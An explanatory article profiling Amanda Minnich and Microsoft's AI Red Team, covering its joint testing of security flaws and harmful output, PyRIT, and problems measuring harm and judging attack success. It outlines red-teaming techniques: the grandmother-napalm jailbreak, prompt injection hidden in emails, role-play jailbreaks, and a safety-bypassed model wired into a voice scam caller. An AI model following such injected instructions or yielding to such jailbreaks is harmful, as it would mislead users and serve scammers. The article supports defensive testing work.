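# Amanda Minnich on testing generative AI for social harms as well as security flaws

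## Who Amanda Minnich is and why she tests for harmful output as well as security flaws

Amanda Minnich is a computer scientist who leads a research group within the Microsoft AI Red Team. The team attacks Microsoft's AI models and products before release and reports the problems it finds to the people who must fix them. It now focuses mainly on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or computer code rather than sorting or scoring their input. AI red teaming means testing such a system by acting as an attacker or an ordinary user to find how it fails.

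Minnich thinks these tests should look for both security flaws and harmful output. A security flaw is a weakness that lets someone steal or alter data, gain access they should not have, or take over a system. Harmful output, such as hate speech, stereotypes or encouragement of self-harm, falls under what Microsoft calls responsible-AI harm, which is harm that comes from what a system produces. Security testers have looked for conventional flaws for decades, but people in security and in government disagree about the newer question of whether they should also look for stereotypes.

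Minnich speaks for herself in podcasts and training videos, but the fullest account of the approach is a January 2025 paper on the lessons of attacking 100 generative AI products. She is the second of its 26 authors, so the paper is good evidence of what the team thinks but weaker evidence of what she would say on her own. It draws on about 80 operations since 2021. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). About three quarters of the products were therefore things Microsoft had built around a model.

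### From malware to language models

Minnich has worked on machine learning and security together since 2012. At Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, and at the security company Mandiant, she used machine learning to classify malicious software and sort it into families, according to SC Media's profile *Amanda Minnich*. She then used graph clustering, which groups accounts by the links between them, to look for foreign election interference, spam and abuse at Twitter. She also worked there on content moderation, which involves finding and handling posts that break a platform's rules.

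She joined the AI Red Team in 2021, three years after Microsoft set it up, and spent three and a half years as an operator, the team's word for someone who carries out the tests. In late 2024 she began to lead a new group inside the team, Long-Term Ops and Research. By then she was a Principal Research Manager, according to Microsoft's conference speaker page *Amanda Minnich*. She later said on the Azure Security Podcast, which Microsoft employees host, that the group's members set up a scenario in which an AI system can go wrong, attack it, try a defense and attack again.

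Her post does not seem to have changed in 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published that November, describes how poisoned training data can turn AI coding tools against their users. Its byline lists her alongside the AI Red Team but gives no job title, so she could have been promoted or changed roles within Microsoft.

### How AI red teaming differs from the older kind

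The term "red teaming" came to AI from computer security. In a traditional operation, testers imitate an advanced adversary, such as a hostile state's hackers. They try to avoid detection, may take several months, and look only for security flaws. On an early 2024 episode of the Azure Security Podcast, Minnich contrasted this with AI red teaming. (The automatic transcript has no speaker labels, but the next speaker, her colleague Pete Bryan, credits the account to "Amanda".) At Microsoft, the product's owners know about the test and get findings as it goes along. An operation lasts two to three weeks and also covers bias, stereotyping and abusive content. The testers play harmless users as well as malicious ones.

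Minnich presents Microsoft's 2025 video series *AI Red Teaming 101* with Gary Lopez, a former member of the team. The series describes traditional red teaming as double-blind, with testers who try to go unnoticed, while AI red teaming tends to be single-blind because the product team knows that the testers are at work. Bryan (2024) used the same contrast in conference slides, so it looks more like a standard in-house explanation than Minnich's own distinction.

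The short schedule is fairly new. Before large language models became popular, the team spent three or four months on each engagement, often on a model already in use, and had time to do some research. By early 2024 the team had grown roughly sevenfold in a year and a half and was testing products before they shipped. Shorter engagements obviously allow less depth, but the product team now gets findings while it can still act on them.

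In a typical operation, the testers write a plan, share it with the product team and work through the scenarios in it. The work includes ordinary web-application hacking and typing prompts into a chat window to see what comes back. For broader coverage, the team uses PyRIT, its own open-source tool, to send test prompts to a model, tens of thousands of them on some operations. PyRIT also scores the replies, though scoring a reply for harm is much harder than confirming a break-in.

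Testers play two roles, the adversarial user and the benign user. An adversarial user tries to make the system misbehave, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training or instructions. In a well-known example from the podcast episode, a user asks the model to play a late grandmother who worked in a chemical plant and used to tell the recipe for napalm as a bedtime story. A benign user encounters the failure by accident.

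Because of how developers make these models, failures are to be expected even without an attacker. In the video series, Minnich explains that during pre-training a model learns to predict text from enormous collections of books, websites and code, and takes in whatever bias, misinformation and harmful material they contain. Developers teach it what to refuse only afterwards. She calls this later training brittle because small changes of wording, tone or context can get past it. Presumably an innocent change of wording can too, which is a reason to test with ordinary questions as well as clever ones.

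### The five parts of a failure

The Lessons paper uses one scheme to describe all these failures, breaking each into the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Minnich and her co-authors illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarizes email. The right-hand column below applies it to a worry Minnich raised on the podcast in 2024, that models fabricate medical information and do so more often about groups on whom there is less data.

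| Part | What it covers | A scammer's email | A patient's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The whole model or application under test | An assistant that summarizes a user's email | A chatbot that answers health questions |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A scammer | Someone who wants advice |
| Techniques | What that person does | Hides instructions for the assistant in an email | Asks an ordinary question |
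| Weakness | What makes the failure possible | The model cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from the text of an email | The training data hold little about people like the patient |
| Impact | What follows | The assistant displays a malicious link, and a user who clicks it may lose data or install malware | The patient gets wrong advice and may act on it |

The scammer uses a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions in a model's input that the model follows as if they came from its operator. A conventional security team would recognize everything in that column. It would have more trouble with the patient's case, because no one breaks in and every part of the software works as designed. The scheme covers both cases because a tester fills in who the actor is and what happened, and the actor doesn't have to be malicious.

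Minnich and her co-authors think harmful output is probably worse when a benign user receives it than when an attacker coaxes it out. This ranking is easy to defend for insults, stereotypes and bad advice. A benign user has no warning and may well believe the output, whereas an attacker who spends an hour extracting a racist joke expects it and asked for it. A failure on a common question can also happen more often, because it can recur every time someone asks and doesn't require a skilled attacker.

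This ranking doesn't apply to every kind of output, though. Instructions for making a nerve agent are far more dangerous to give to someone who wanted them than to someone who stumbled on them. The benign case seems worse when the output itself causes the harm, and the adversarial case seems worse when the user can use the output to harm someone else.

### Minnich's reasons for the wide scope

On the podcast, Minnich said that researchers who study fairness in machine learning had raised concerns about bias and stereotyping for years before generative AI arrived. She said the industry can no longer avoid the subject because people can use large language models for so many things, with so many possible harms, and she was glad to see the attention.

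That is a strong argument that somebody must test for harmful output, but it does not show that a red team with roots in computer security should do it. Her other reason comes closer to justifying that choice. She said much of the work feels to her like content moderation, which she had done at Twitter. The material that testers must recognize is similar, and so are the filters that other teams build to block it. In both kinds of work, the company builds a detector, people find a way around it, and the company adjusts. That cycle is familiar to anyone who has fought spam or worked in security.

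The comparison is imperfect, but the difference, if anything, strengthens her case. A moderator at Twitter judged what other people had written, whereas a slur from a Microsoft assistant is written by Microsoft's own product, and the company has no one else to blame. On the podcast, Minnich introduced bias, stereotyping and abusive content as things that bear on "reputational harm", which suggests that the company has a commercial motive for this testing as well as a moral one. The two motives can lead to different priorities, because a harm that embarrasses Microsoft in a screenshot will get attention sooner than one that goes unnoticed because the people affected have no audience.

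Her colleagues add the practical argument that the two kinds of failure are connected. On the same podcast, a speaker who is almost certainly Bryan, since he refers to what "Amanda said" moments before, called them "very interlinked" and said that security issues can lead to responsible-AI harms, and potentially the reverse. In the video series, a speaker who is apparently Lopez recommends testing safety and security together because they often overlap. For example, the same jailbreak prompt that gets a chatbot to write abuse may get a more powerful system to delete a database, if the database's only protection is an instruction to leave it alone.

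But the overlap is mostly in technique, and it covers the adversarial half of the work. It gives a red team no particular reason to ask a model ordinary medical questions. The case for testing benign use has to rest on the harm itself and on the red team's position as often the last checkpoint before release, according to the video series.

The team also teaches this joint approach. Its course for the security conference Black Hat, *AI Red Teaming in Practice (Online)*, has three parts, which cover traditional software flaws in AI systems, flaws specific to AI, and responsible-AI harms. The course description calls the team the first to combine responsible-AI and security red teaming. Elsewhere Microsoft claims only to be "one of the first", which is the safer claim. A later course under Minnich and Lopez, Informa Connect's *Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems*, still includes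 "Content and Societal Harms" as one of six topics. The other five are technical, covering AI fundamentals, attacks through the wording of a single prompt, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, agents, and open-source tools.

### The case for a narrower scope

Nathan Hamiel, who leads research at the firm Kudelski Security, organized the 2024 Black Hat panel on AI safety in which Minnich took part. He disagrees with the joint approach over the order of work. Before the event he told Goodchild (2024), in *Ensuring AI Safety While Balancing Innovation*, "You can't start addressing the human harms until you address the technical harms". In the same interview, though, he called safety part of security, and his own checklist covers whether a product is secure, private, aligned and reliable.

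He is right about the order for many failures. If an outsider can rewrite a chatbot's instructions, a careful study of its tone is wasted, because the outsider can change the tone. His rule also gives a small company with two testers a place to start. But it does not work for the patient in the table, because that case has no usual technical repair to make first. A team that waited until it had dealt with every security flaw would never get to the patient, because security work never ends.

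Another objection is that a company's claim to have red-teamed a system may mean little. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent industry exercises and the research literature. They accept red teaming as a "big-tent idea" for reducing the harms of generative AI, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning a show of protection rather than real protection. A wider scope makes it easier for a company to say it has tested for everything when it has tested each thing thinly. Microsoft partly answers this objection by describing red teaming as a first step, followed by separate work on measuring and managing risk.

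Still, a two- or three-week operation has limited time, and testing for one risk leaves less of it for the others. On the 2024 podcast, a speaker, evidently Bryan, advised companies starting their own red teams to concentrate on where their risks lie, because covering everything is a massive task. The list of risks has grown since. Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* describes the remit of Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, as classic security plus trustworthiness, national security, autonomy, cyber risk and dangerous capabilities such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

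The British government has chosen to focus on security rather than bias, a choice that Minnich's team declines to make. Its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would instead concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and build up evidence for policymakers. Ten days later, the government added in a statement to Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

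The government dropped harms that involve no crime and no threat to the nation, the largest of which is bias. This is not quite a choice of security flaws over harmful output, because AI-made images of child abuse are harmful output and remain on the institute's list. The narrower list gives the institute focus and probably some protection from political attacks, since arguments about bias and free speech divide the public in a way that arguments about nerve agents do not.

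The loss drew immediate criticism. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Independent in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he was deeply concerned. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* included more specific criticism that the narrower remit could leave a whole range of social harms unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether anyone else would take them up. It also cited the International AI Safety Report, which had found that discrimination was already a well-established harm of AI.

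A public institute can argue that bias is another regulator's responsibility. Microsoft has a weaker case for leaving it to others because, as Hamiel said, a company that delivers a product to customers cannot blame the model provider when it goes wrong. If the company that ships an assistant does not check what it tells patients, a patient may be the first to find an error.

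## Why harmful and biased output is harder to measure than a security flaw

Suppose a tester finds a question that makes a health chatbot give dangerous advice. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that the tester still can't say how often this question, or one like it, will get a bad answer, because the model's replies vary from run to run. They add that nobody understands the inside of a large model well enough to explain why it gave that answer, or what other wording would have the same effect. They also note that people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful, and that a company needs a detailed written policy to decide.

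By contrast, they describe conventional security flaws as "usually reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity". For example, a customer of an online shop might be able to read a stranger's invoice by changing the number in a page's address. This works every time, the cause is a missing check on who is asking, and a programmer can add the check.

That contrast mixes two differences, though, because the shop runs on ordinary software and the chatbot runs on a language model. A prompt injection that makes an email assistant leak a message is a security flaw by anyone's definition, but it may work on one attempt and fail on the next for reasons no one can trace. It's hard to know how often any language model failure happens or why, but the difficulty specific to harmful output is that people disagree about what counts as harm.

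### How often a model fails, and why

To measure how much a model's behavior varies, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, while changing the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Another model labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model tested, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should pick the most likely word every time, 5% to 12% of the requests changed label, partly because the labeling itself was inconsistent. Larger commercial models may vary less.

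Among requests for copyrighted material, 89% fell below Larsen's threshold for stability, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suspects that models respond less consistently when it is unclear what counts as harmful. That is plausible, but the same ambiguity could also lead the model that assigns the labels to make mistakes. Either way, it is hard to estimate how often a harm occurs without first defining it.

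On the Azure Security Podcast in 2024, Minnich said that her team mostly works with closed models and can't inspect their weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model produces. This makes it harder to find the cause of a problem, or a remedy for a whole class of problems, and pushes the work towards what she called "whack a mole". For example, a product team might block one insulting sentence about a group, and a tester might then get the same insult in other words. Open weights would help researchers look for causes, but wouldn't be enough to give them the understanding of large models that Bullwinkel and colleagues say is missing.

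### The test of an image generator

In one operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias without attacking it. The testers acted as average users and wrote prompts about people in common scenes, such as a secretary or a boss, without specifying gender, so the model had to choose. They sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the genders of the people in the images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four images for one prompt, which describes a standing secretary talking to a seated boss in a conference room. They don't give proportions for any prompt, so readers can't tell how lopsided the results were.

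An invented example shows what the proportions could have added. Suppose 45 of the 50 secretaries, or 90%, looked like women. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true proportion, would run from about 79% to 96%. Fifty images would therefore be enough to show that the model draws secretaries as women far more often than as men.

Fifty runs are much less useful for measuring a rare failure. In another invented example, 50 runs of a different prompt produce nothing harmful. A model that fails 6% of the time would still produce no failures in 50 runs about one time in 20 (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate could still be about 6%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 runs without a failure.

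Neither calculation shows which proportion would be fair. Someone who thinks a model should draw men and women equally often will call 90% badly biased, while someone who thinks it should match the workforce will call it accurate if nine in ten secretaries in that country are women. Another critic might care more about how often the model pairs a female secretary with a male boss, which requires a different count. More images would narrow the interval around 90% but wouldn't settle these disagreements.

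### What PyRIT automates

The team's tool PyRIT makes large numbers of runs practical. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe it in *PyRIT* as a chain of parts that testers can combine as they like. A tester starts with a stored prompt or writes a new one. A converter can then change it, for instance by translating it, rephrasing it or putting the text into an image. PyRIT sends the result to the model and saves both versions of the prompt and the reply. It then passes the reply to a scorer, which may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model. For a longer attack, a second language model can read each reply and write the next message.

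In a demonstration, they used PyRIT to play Gandalf, a public game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. It got the passwords for the first four of the game's ten levels. Scoring was easy because a reply either contains the password or doesn't. Scoring a reply as demeaning is harder because there is no set text to check for, so the scorer has to interpret the reply.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trust automated scoring for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less so in specialist fields. Later work suggests that even simple scoring can go wrong when someone is attacking the model. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers in Munich and Montreal collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful. The human labelers considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other automated judges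 on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance.

This deliberately hard sample left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the result doesn't mean that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. But a red team that relies on an automated scorer would count these same replies as successes. Some attacks make the problem worse by trying up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives them many chances to produce a harmless reply that the judge marks as harmful. Running more prompts can therefore make the estimate more precise without correcting the judge's errors.

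### Why the team separates red teaming from benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. At Microsoft, partner teams run benchmarks, while the AI Red Team looks for problems the benchmarks don't cover. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that benchmarks are better for comparing models, because every model gets the same prompts. But someone has to know about a harm before writing prompts to test for it, and a fixed set of prompts can't suit every setting where a company might use a model.

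Their example is a test of whether a state-of-the-art model could help automate scams. The testers got past the model's safety training and gave it a scammer's objective and some persuasion techniques. They then connected it to speech-to-text software and realistic text-to-speech software, so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A benchmark might have shown whether the model would agree to write a scam, but it probably wouldn't have shown that a few readily available tools could turn the model into an automated caller.

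The test was a proof of concept, and the paper gives no figures for how many people the system would fool. The result is enough to warn a product team about a new danger, but not to compare how well different models scam people. Once the danger is known, someone can write a benchmark for it, so the two methods can inform each other.

Benchmarks also preserve their makers' ideas of harm. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or reuse datasets for red teaming, and compared four well-known datasets. In AdvBench, harm means a breach of a model's safety constraints, whereas HH-RLHF relies on the preferences of human raters. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without either score being wrong. Red teaming also depends on the tester's idea of harm, because a tester who finds a new kind of harm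 has to judge that it is harmful.

### Whether better definitions would help

In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, think the field has skipped a step. They point out that social scientists have been measuring disputed ideas such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years. Social scientists usually start with a broad idea and narrow it to an explicit definition. Next they build an instrument that fits the definition, such as instructions for people who label text, and only then take measurements.

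Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers would first choose the groups, then list patterns of language that demean them, such as comparing people to animals or a disease, and then count how often each pattern occurs. Writing the definition down separately lets people outside engineering argue with it. A disabled reader, for instance, might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

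Developers of AI tests often go straight from a broad concept to a test without defining the concept precisely. According to Wallach and colleagues, this happened with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes. Their developers gave only general definitions, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype. The dispute over the 45 secretaries is about the same question. With an explicit definition, everyone would at least have counted the same thing.

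Vague definitions also make comparisons between models unreliable. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both measure it accurately. All six researchers behind this criticism work at Microsoft or its research division.

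Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The first method got 392 tries at each harmful request, while the second got one. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, they sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with no jailbreak but at a very high temperature. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests.

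Judges can distort a comparison too, even when they are equally accurate on both models. The rate that a tester should expect to report is:

reported rate = (share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two models each give a harmful reply half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. With the first model, it catches 90% of the harmful replies but wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so it reports a harmful-reply rate of 60%. With the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it reports 46%. The second model looks safer, although both give harmful replies equally often. This is a realistic worry, since *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found that the gap between them varied substantially with the model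 and the attack.

Much of the trouble, then, comes from loose definitions and careless comparisons, which researchers can fix. In the *Coin Flip* study, reviewers checked 90 of the human labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether a reply was harmful, so people can evidently agree when the instructions are clear. But agreement was this high partly because the labelers only had to judge whether the model had gone along with a harmful request, which is simpler than judging harm. Malicious code that would never run, for example, still counted as harmful.

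A clear definition helps more with some harms than with others. Everyone agrees that a scam victim who loses money has been harmed, so the remaining question is how often the scam would work. In the secretaries example, choosing a definition means taking a side on whether a model should reflect the world or correct for it. Minnich and her co-authors are right that harmful output can be subjective, but this applies much more to bias and offensive language than to fraud.

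### How objective security scores are

Microsoft's own rules reflect the contrast in the Lessons paper between security flaws and harmful output. For AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data without the victim clicking on anything, and one step lower if the victim has to click. Microsoft says that "at this stage" it gives no severity rating to reports of hate speech, unfair treatment or encouragement of self-harm, and only classes them as in or out of scope for investigation. The software company Red Hat goes further and does not classify harmful content as a security vulnerability.

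Security severity is less objective than these rules suggest. The usual measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), turns an analyst's answers about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to assess common types of flaw, and the users answered several of the questions inconsistently. When 59 of them assessed the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave a different severity rating. The researchers had picked flaws that they expected to cause disagreement, so everyday scoring may be more consistent. Of all the participants, 85% considered the system inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

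Different scoring systems disagree as well. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues applied four of them to 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found very little agreement (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025). This is weaker evidence of subjectivity, because the systems have different purposes. CVSS, for example, rates how severe a flaw is, while another system estimates the chance that someone will exploit it within 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) likewise cites that research for the view that the systems measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same fault in comparisons of jailbreaks.

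Second opinions on the severity of security flaws are also becoming rarer. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to score reported flaws itself even when the submitting organization had already done so. It stopped doing this routinely in April 2026, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.

So the Lessons paper overstates how easy it is to grade a security flaw, though its claims about reproducing and explaining one are better supported. Security analysts mostly disagree about how serious a flaw is. One might give the online shop's leaking invoices a 5 and another an 8, but both would tell the shop to fix the page. With the 50 secretaries, people might disagree about whether anything needs fixing.

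## What cultural, medical and other expertise adds to the tests

Because people disagree about what counts as harm, the result of a test depends partly on who carries it out. Bullwinkel and colleagues name three things that people bring to red teaming and that automated tools can support but not replace. Subject expertise lets a tester judge whether technical content is correct or dangerous, cultural competence helps them see how people of a particular language and society will understand a reply, and emotional intelligence helps them judge how it will make someone feel.

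The Microsoft team tries to hire for all of these. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the team's founder, writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that members are fluent in 17 languages between them and that 95% speak more than one. They include experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology, as well as military veterans and former prisoners.

### Why an AI judge needs experts

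Bullwinkel and colleagues accept an AI model's judgment on hate speech but trust it less on medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. On several operations, they brought in specialists to assess content that neither they nor a model could evaluate.

They don't explain why, but the reason is probably that the evidence of harm isn't always in the text being judged. A slur or a call for violence is recognizable from its wording, and a language model's training data contains many examples, but whether medical advice is dangerous can depend on facts that the reply leaves out. For example, a chatbot might recommend ibuprofen for a headache, which is fine for most people but risky for someone who takes blood thinners. An AI judge given only that polite, sensible reply may rate it as safe. With weapons, the judge can also make the opposite mistake and rate instructions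 as dangerous when they contain an error that only a specialist would notice. And a judge trained on much the same text as the model under test may make the same factual errors.

The January 2025 claim that "only" experts can evaluate such content accurately is probably too strong now, because AI models have since become much better at science and medicine. A company still has to find out when it can trust an AI judge, and the obvious way is to compare the judge's verdicts with experts' on a sample of replies.

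When the red team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, it similarly checked PyRIT's scores by hand and corrected them where necessary, according to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024), which lists Minnich as a contributor. Better methods are still in development. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to a workshop on topics including how to calibrate automated tests against human expertise. One of the organizers, Bolor-Erdene Jagdagdorj, also worked on the Lessons paper.

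The need for such methods is growing with the workload. The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), compared with about 80 in the nearly four years up to October 2024. A doctor can't read every reply at that scale, but could write the standard an AI judge applies and check some of its judgments.

### The test of Phi-3.5 in four languages

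In August 2024 Microsoft announced Phi-3.5, a family of small multilingual language models. Their safety training was only in English, so it was unclear whether they would also refuse harmful requests in other languages. The red team had fluent speakers test one of the models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, with English for comparison. They translated the same prompts by hand, tried well-known jailbreaks, and drew the model into role-play over several turns.

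Haider and colleagues report similar behavior in all four languages. The model typically refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted the common jailbreaks. It refused slightly more often in English, and it often answered in English when the request was in another language. But role-play led it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English.

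The same report contains automated measurements in more languages, and those results are less consistent. The table shows results for the version of Phi-3.5 that the red team tested.

| Language | Malicious prompts refused | Harmful text continued | Agreement with people on toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 66% | 0.7% | 0.29 |
| French | 87% | 1.0% | 0.38 |
| German | 88% | 1.0% | 0.25 |
| Japanese | 71% | 0.8% | 0.29 |
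| Spanish | 88% | 0.8% | 0.28 |

The model refused far fewer malicious prompts in Chinese and Japanese than in the European languages. But in a separate test, when prompted to continue a harmful passage, it rarely did so in any language. Perhaps it gave harmless answers to some Chinese prompts instead of refusing them. A competing model from the French company Mistral had a similar gap in refusals, so the gap may also come from the prompts or from GPT-4, the AI model used to classify replies as refusals.

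The last column shows how closely Phi-3.5, acting as an AI judge, agreed with human reviewers on the toxicity of about 1,000 prompts per language. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The scores of 0.25 to 0.38 are low for what Bullwinkel and colleagues treat as a simple task. A larger or newer model would probably do better, and there is no English score on the same test to show how much of the disagreement comes from language. Still, an AI judge that works well on English hate speech needs a separate check in Japanese before anyone relies on it there.

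Haider and colleagues say the red team did not extensively test languages with less training text, and that English safety training may carry over less well to them. Chinese, Spanish and Dutch are all well represented online, so the result is weak evidence about languages such as Telugu or Mongolian. However, Siva Kumar says the team has fluent speakers of both.

Translated prompts can test for the same harm in another language, but they can't reveal an insult that has no English equivalent. The testers also tried role-play set in specifically Dutch and Chinese situations, but the model produced similar content when they prompted it in English, so they found no weakness specific to either culture. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that testers need to translate their prompts and also redefine harms for different political and cultural settings.

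Work on this has continued, though much of it doesn't measure safety. In 2026 Microsoft reported that it had helped launch a leaderboard for speech recognition in 39 African languages, which shows whether a system can transcribe speech but not whether it answers safely. Microsoft is also working with MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, on evaluation across languages and cultures in six locales.

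### The test with a distressed user

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested for psychosocial harm, which is damage to a person's mental health, wellbeing or relationships from dealing with an AI system. Team members played people in distress. Some pretended to have lost a loved one, some asked for mental-health advice, and some said they intended to harm themselves.

The testers held conversations of several turns instead of sending single prompts. Each reply can look kind on its own while the conversation as a whole goes badly, for instance if the chatbot agrees a little more with each hopeless remark. Few researchers seem to test this way. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets, and 19 of them concentrated on single prompts. All 22 had a background in computer science, which may partly explain this.

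Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how the chatbots replied, how many conversations the testers held or how often a reply was risky. The case is therefore useful as an example of a method, but not as evidence of how safe the chatbots were.

To make such judgments more consistent, the team began writing guidelines with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The draft had three parts, which an invented case can illustrate:

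- **Scenario:** the information a tester needs to set up the conversation. A man whose wife died three weeks ago writes late at night that he sees no point in going on.
- **System behaviors:** examples of acceptable and risky replies. Asking whether he is safe and giving him the number of a crisis line might be acceptable, while agreeing that things will never improve would be risky.
- **User impact:** the harms that could follow, separated by severity. They might range from feeling dismissed to attempting suicide.

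The experts first have to agree on the examples, though, which is hard in some cases. If the man wants to keep talking to the chatbot every night, one psychologist might think it keeps him company, while another might think he is using it to avoid his friends.

The guidelines were still in draft in January 2025, and it is unclear whether Microsoft published them. By 2026 the company had adopted a Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires product teams to prevent human-like behavior in their systems and to set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Through an MLCommons task force, it was also discussing with academics, civil society groups and other companies how to define psychosocial risks and measure whether safeguards reduce them.

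Microsoft says that health questions already dominate use of its Copilot assistant on phones, and that nearly one in five health conversations involve people assessing their own symptoms. Siva Kumar concedes that the industry handles psychosocial harms less well than traditional security failures because it has dealt with those failures for longer.

### Minnich's case for a wider range of testers

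Minnich's worry about patients on whom there is little data extends to marginalized groups in general. On the Azure Security Podcast, she said that models learn from the internet, which contains less about these groups than about white men, or the majority, so the models are more likely to be wrong "for the people where it really counts". At the end of the episode, a speaker who is probably Minnich urged developers to involve a wide variety of people, because some problems will be visible only to people whose experience of the technology differs from the developers' own. The speaker listed policymakers, lawyers, linguists, content moderators and security specialists, as well as machine-learning researchers.

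Minnich has long been interested in this. SC Media's profile mentions her outreach work, especially for women in technology, and Microsoft's speaker page lists her as presenting a conference session on diversity in the AI workforce. Others at Microsoft hold similar views. DomainTools' *It Takes a Village to Secure AI* (2025) describes how Raji Vannianathan, who leads Microsoft's work on reports of AI vulnerabilities, started the online community Guardians of AI Safety for researchers, developers, red teamers and policy people.

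Models probably treat some groups worse than others. Haider and colleagues warn that Phi-3 may work less well in varieties of English that are rarer in its training data than standard American English. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models assigned speakers of African-American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English. That experiment suggests a somewhat different cause from the one Minnich gives. A model trained on too little data about a group will make mistakes about it, but a model can also learn prejudice from plentiful text about the group. More data would reduce the mistakes but might make the prejudice worse.

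The evidence that a more varied team finds more of these failures is weaker. Minnich's colleague Pete Bryan said on the podcast that people from elsewhere in Microsoft had joined some operations and thought of harms that the team hadn't considered. That is believable, but newcomers of any background might have done the same. A better test would give teams with different mixes of people the same model and the same amount of time, then compare what they found.

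Even without such a test, her advice makes sense for harms that take particular knowledge to recognize. An outsider may miss a coded insult that someone who grew up hearing it will recognize at once. A doctor who treats patients from an underrepresented group may be better at spotting wrong medical advice about them than a tester who belongs to the group but has no medical training.

### What the work costs the testers

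The people best placed to notice an insult are often those it is aimed at, so a company that follows Minnich's advice may give the most unpleasant work to the people whom that work hurts most. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) warn that asking marginalized people to explain their own marginalization can become exploitative. They say it is unclear whether companies rely unfairly on minority employees to do this. The essay's four authors work at Microsoft Research, but they draw on earlier studies and not on inside information about the company.

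Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming carries its own mental-health risk. Content moderators look at material other people made, but red teamers have to help make it. A tester might, for example, adopt the views and coded language of white supremacists to see whether a model will write racist propaganda. The paper cites research in which red teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

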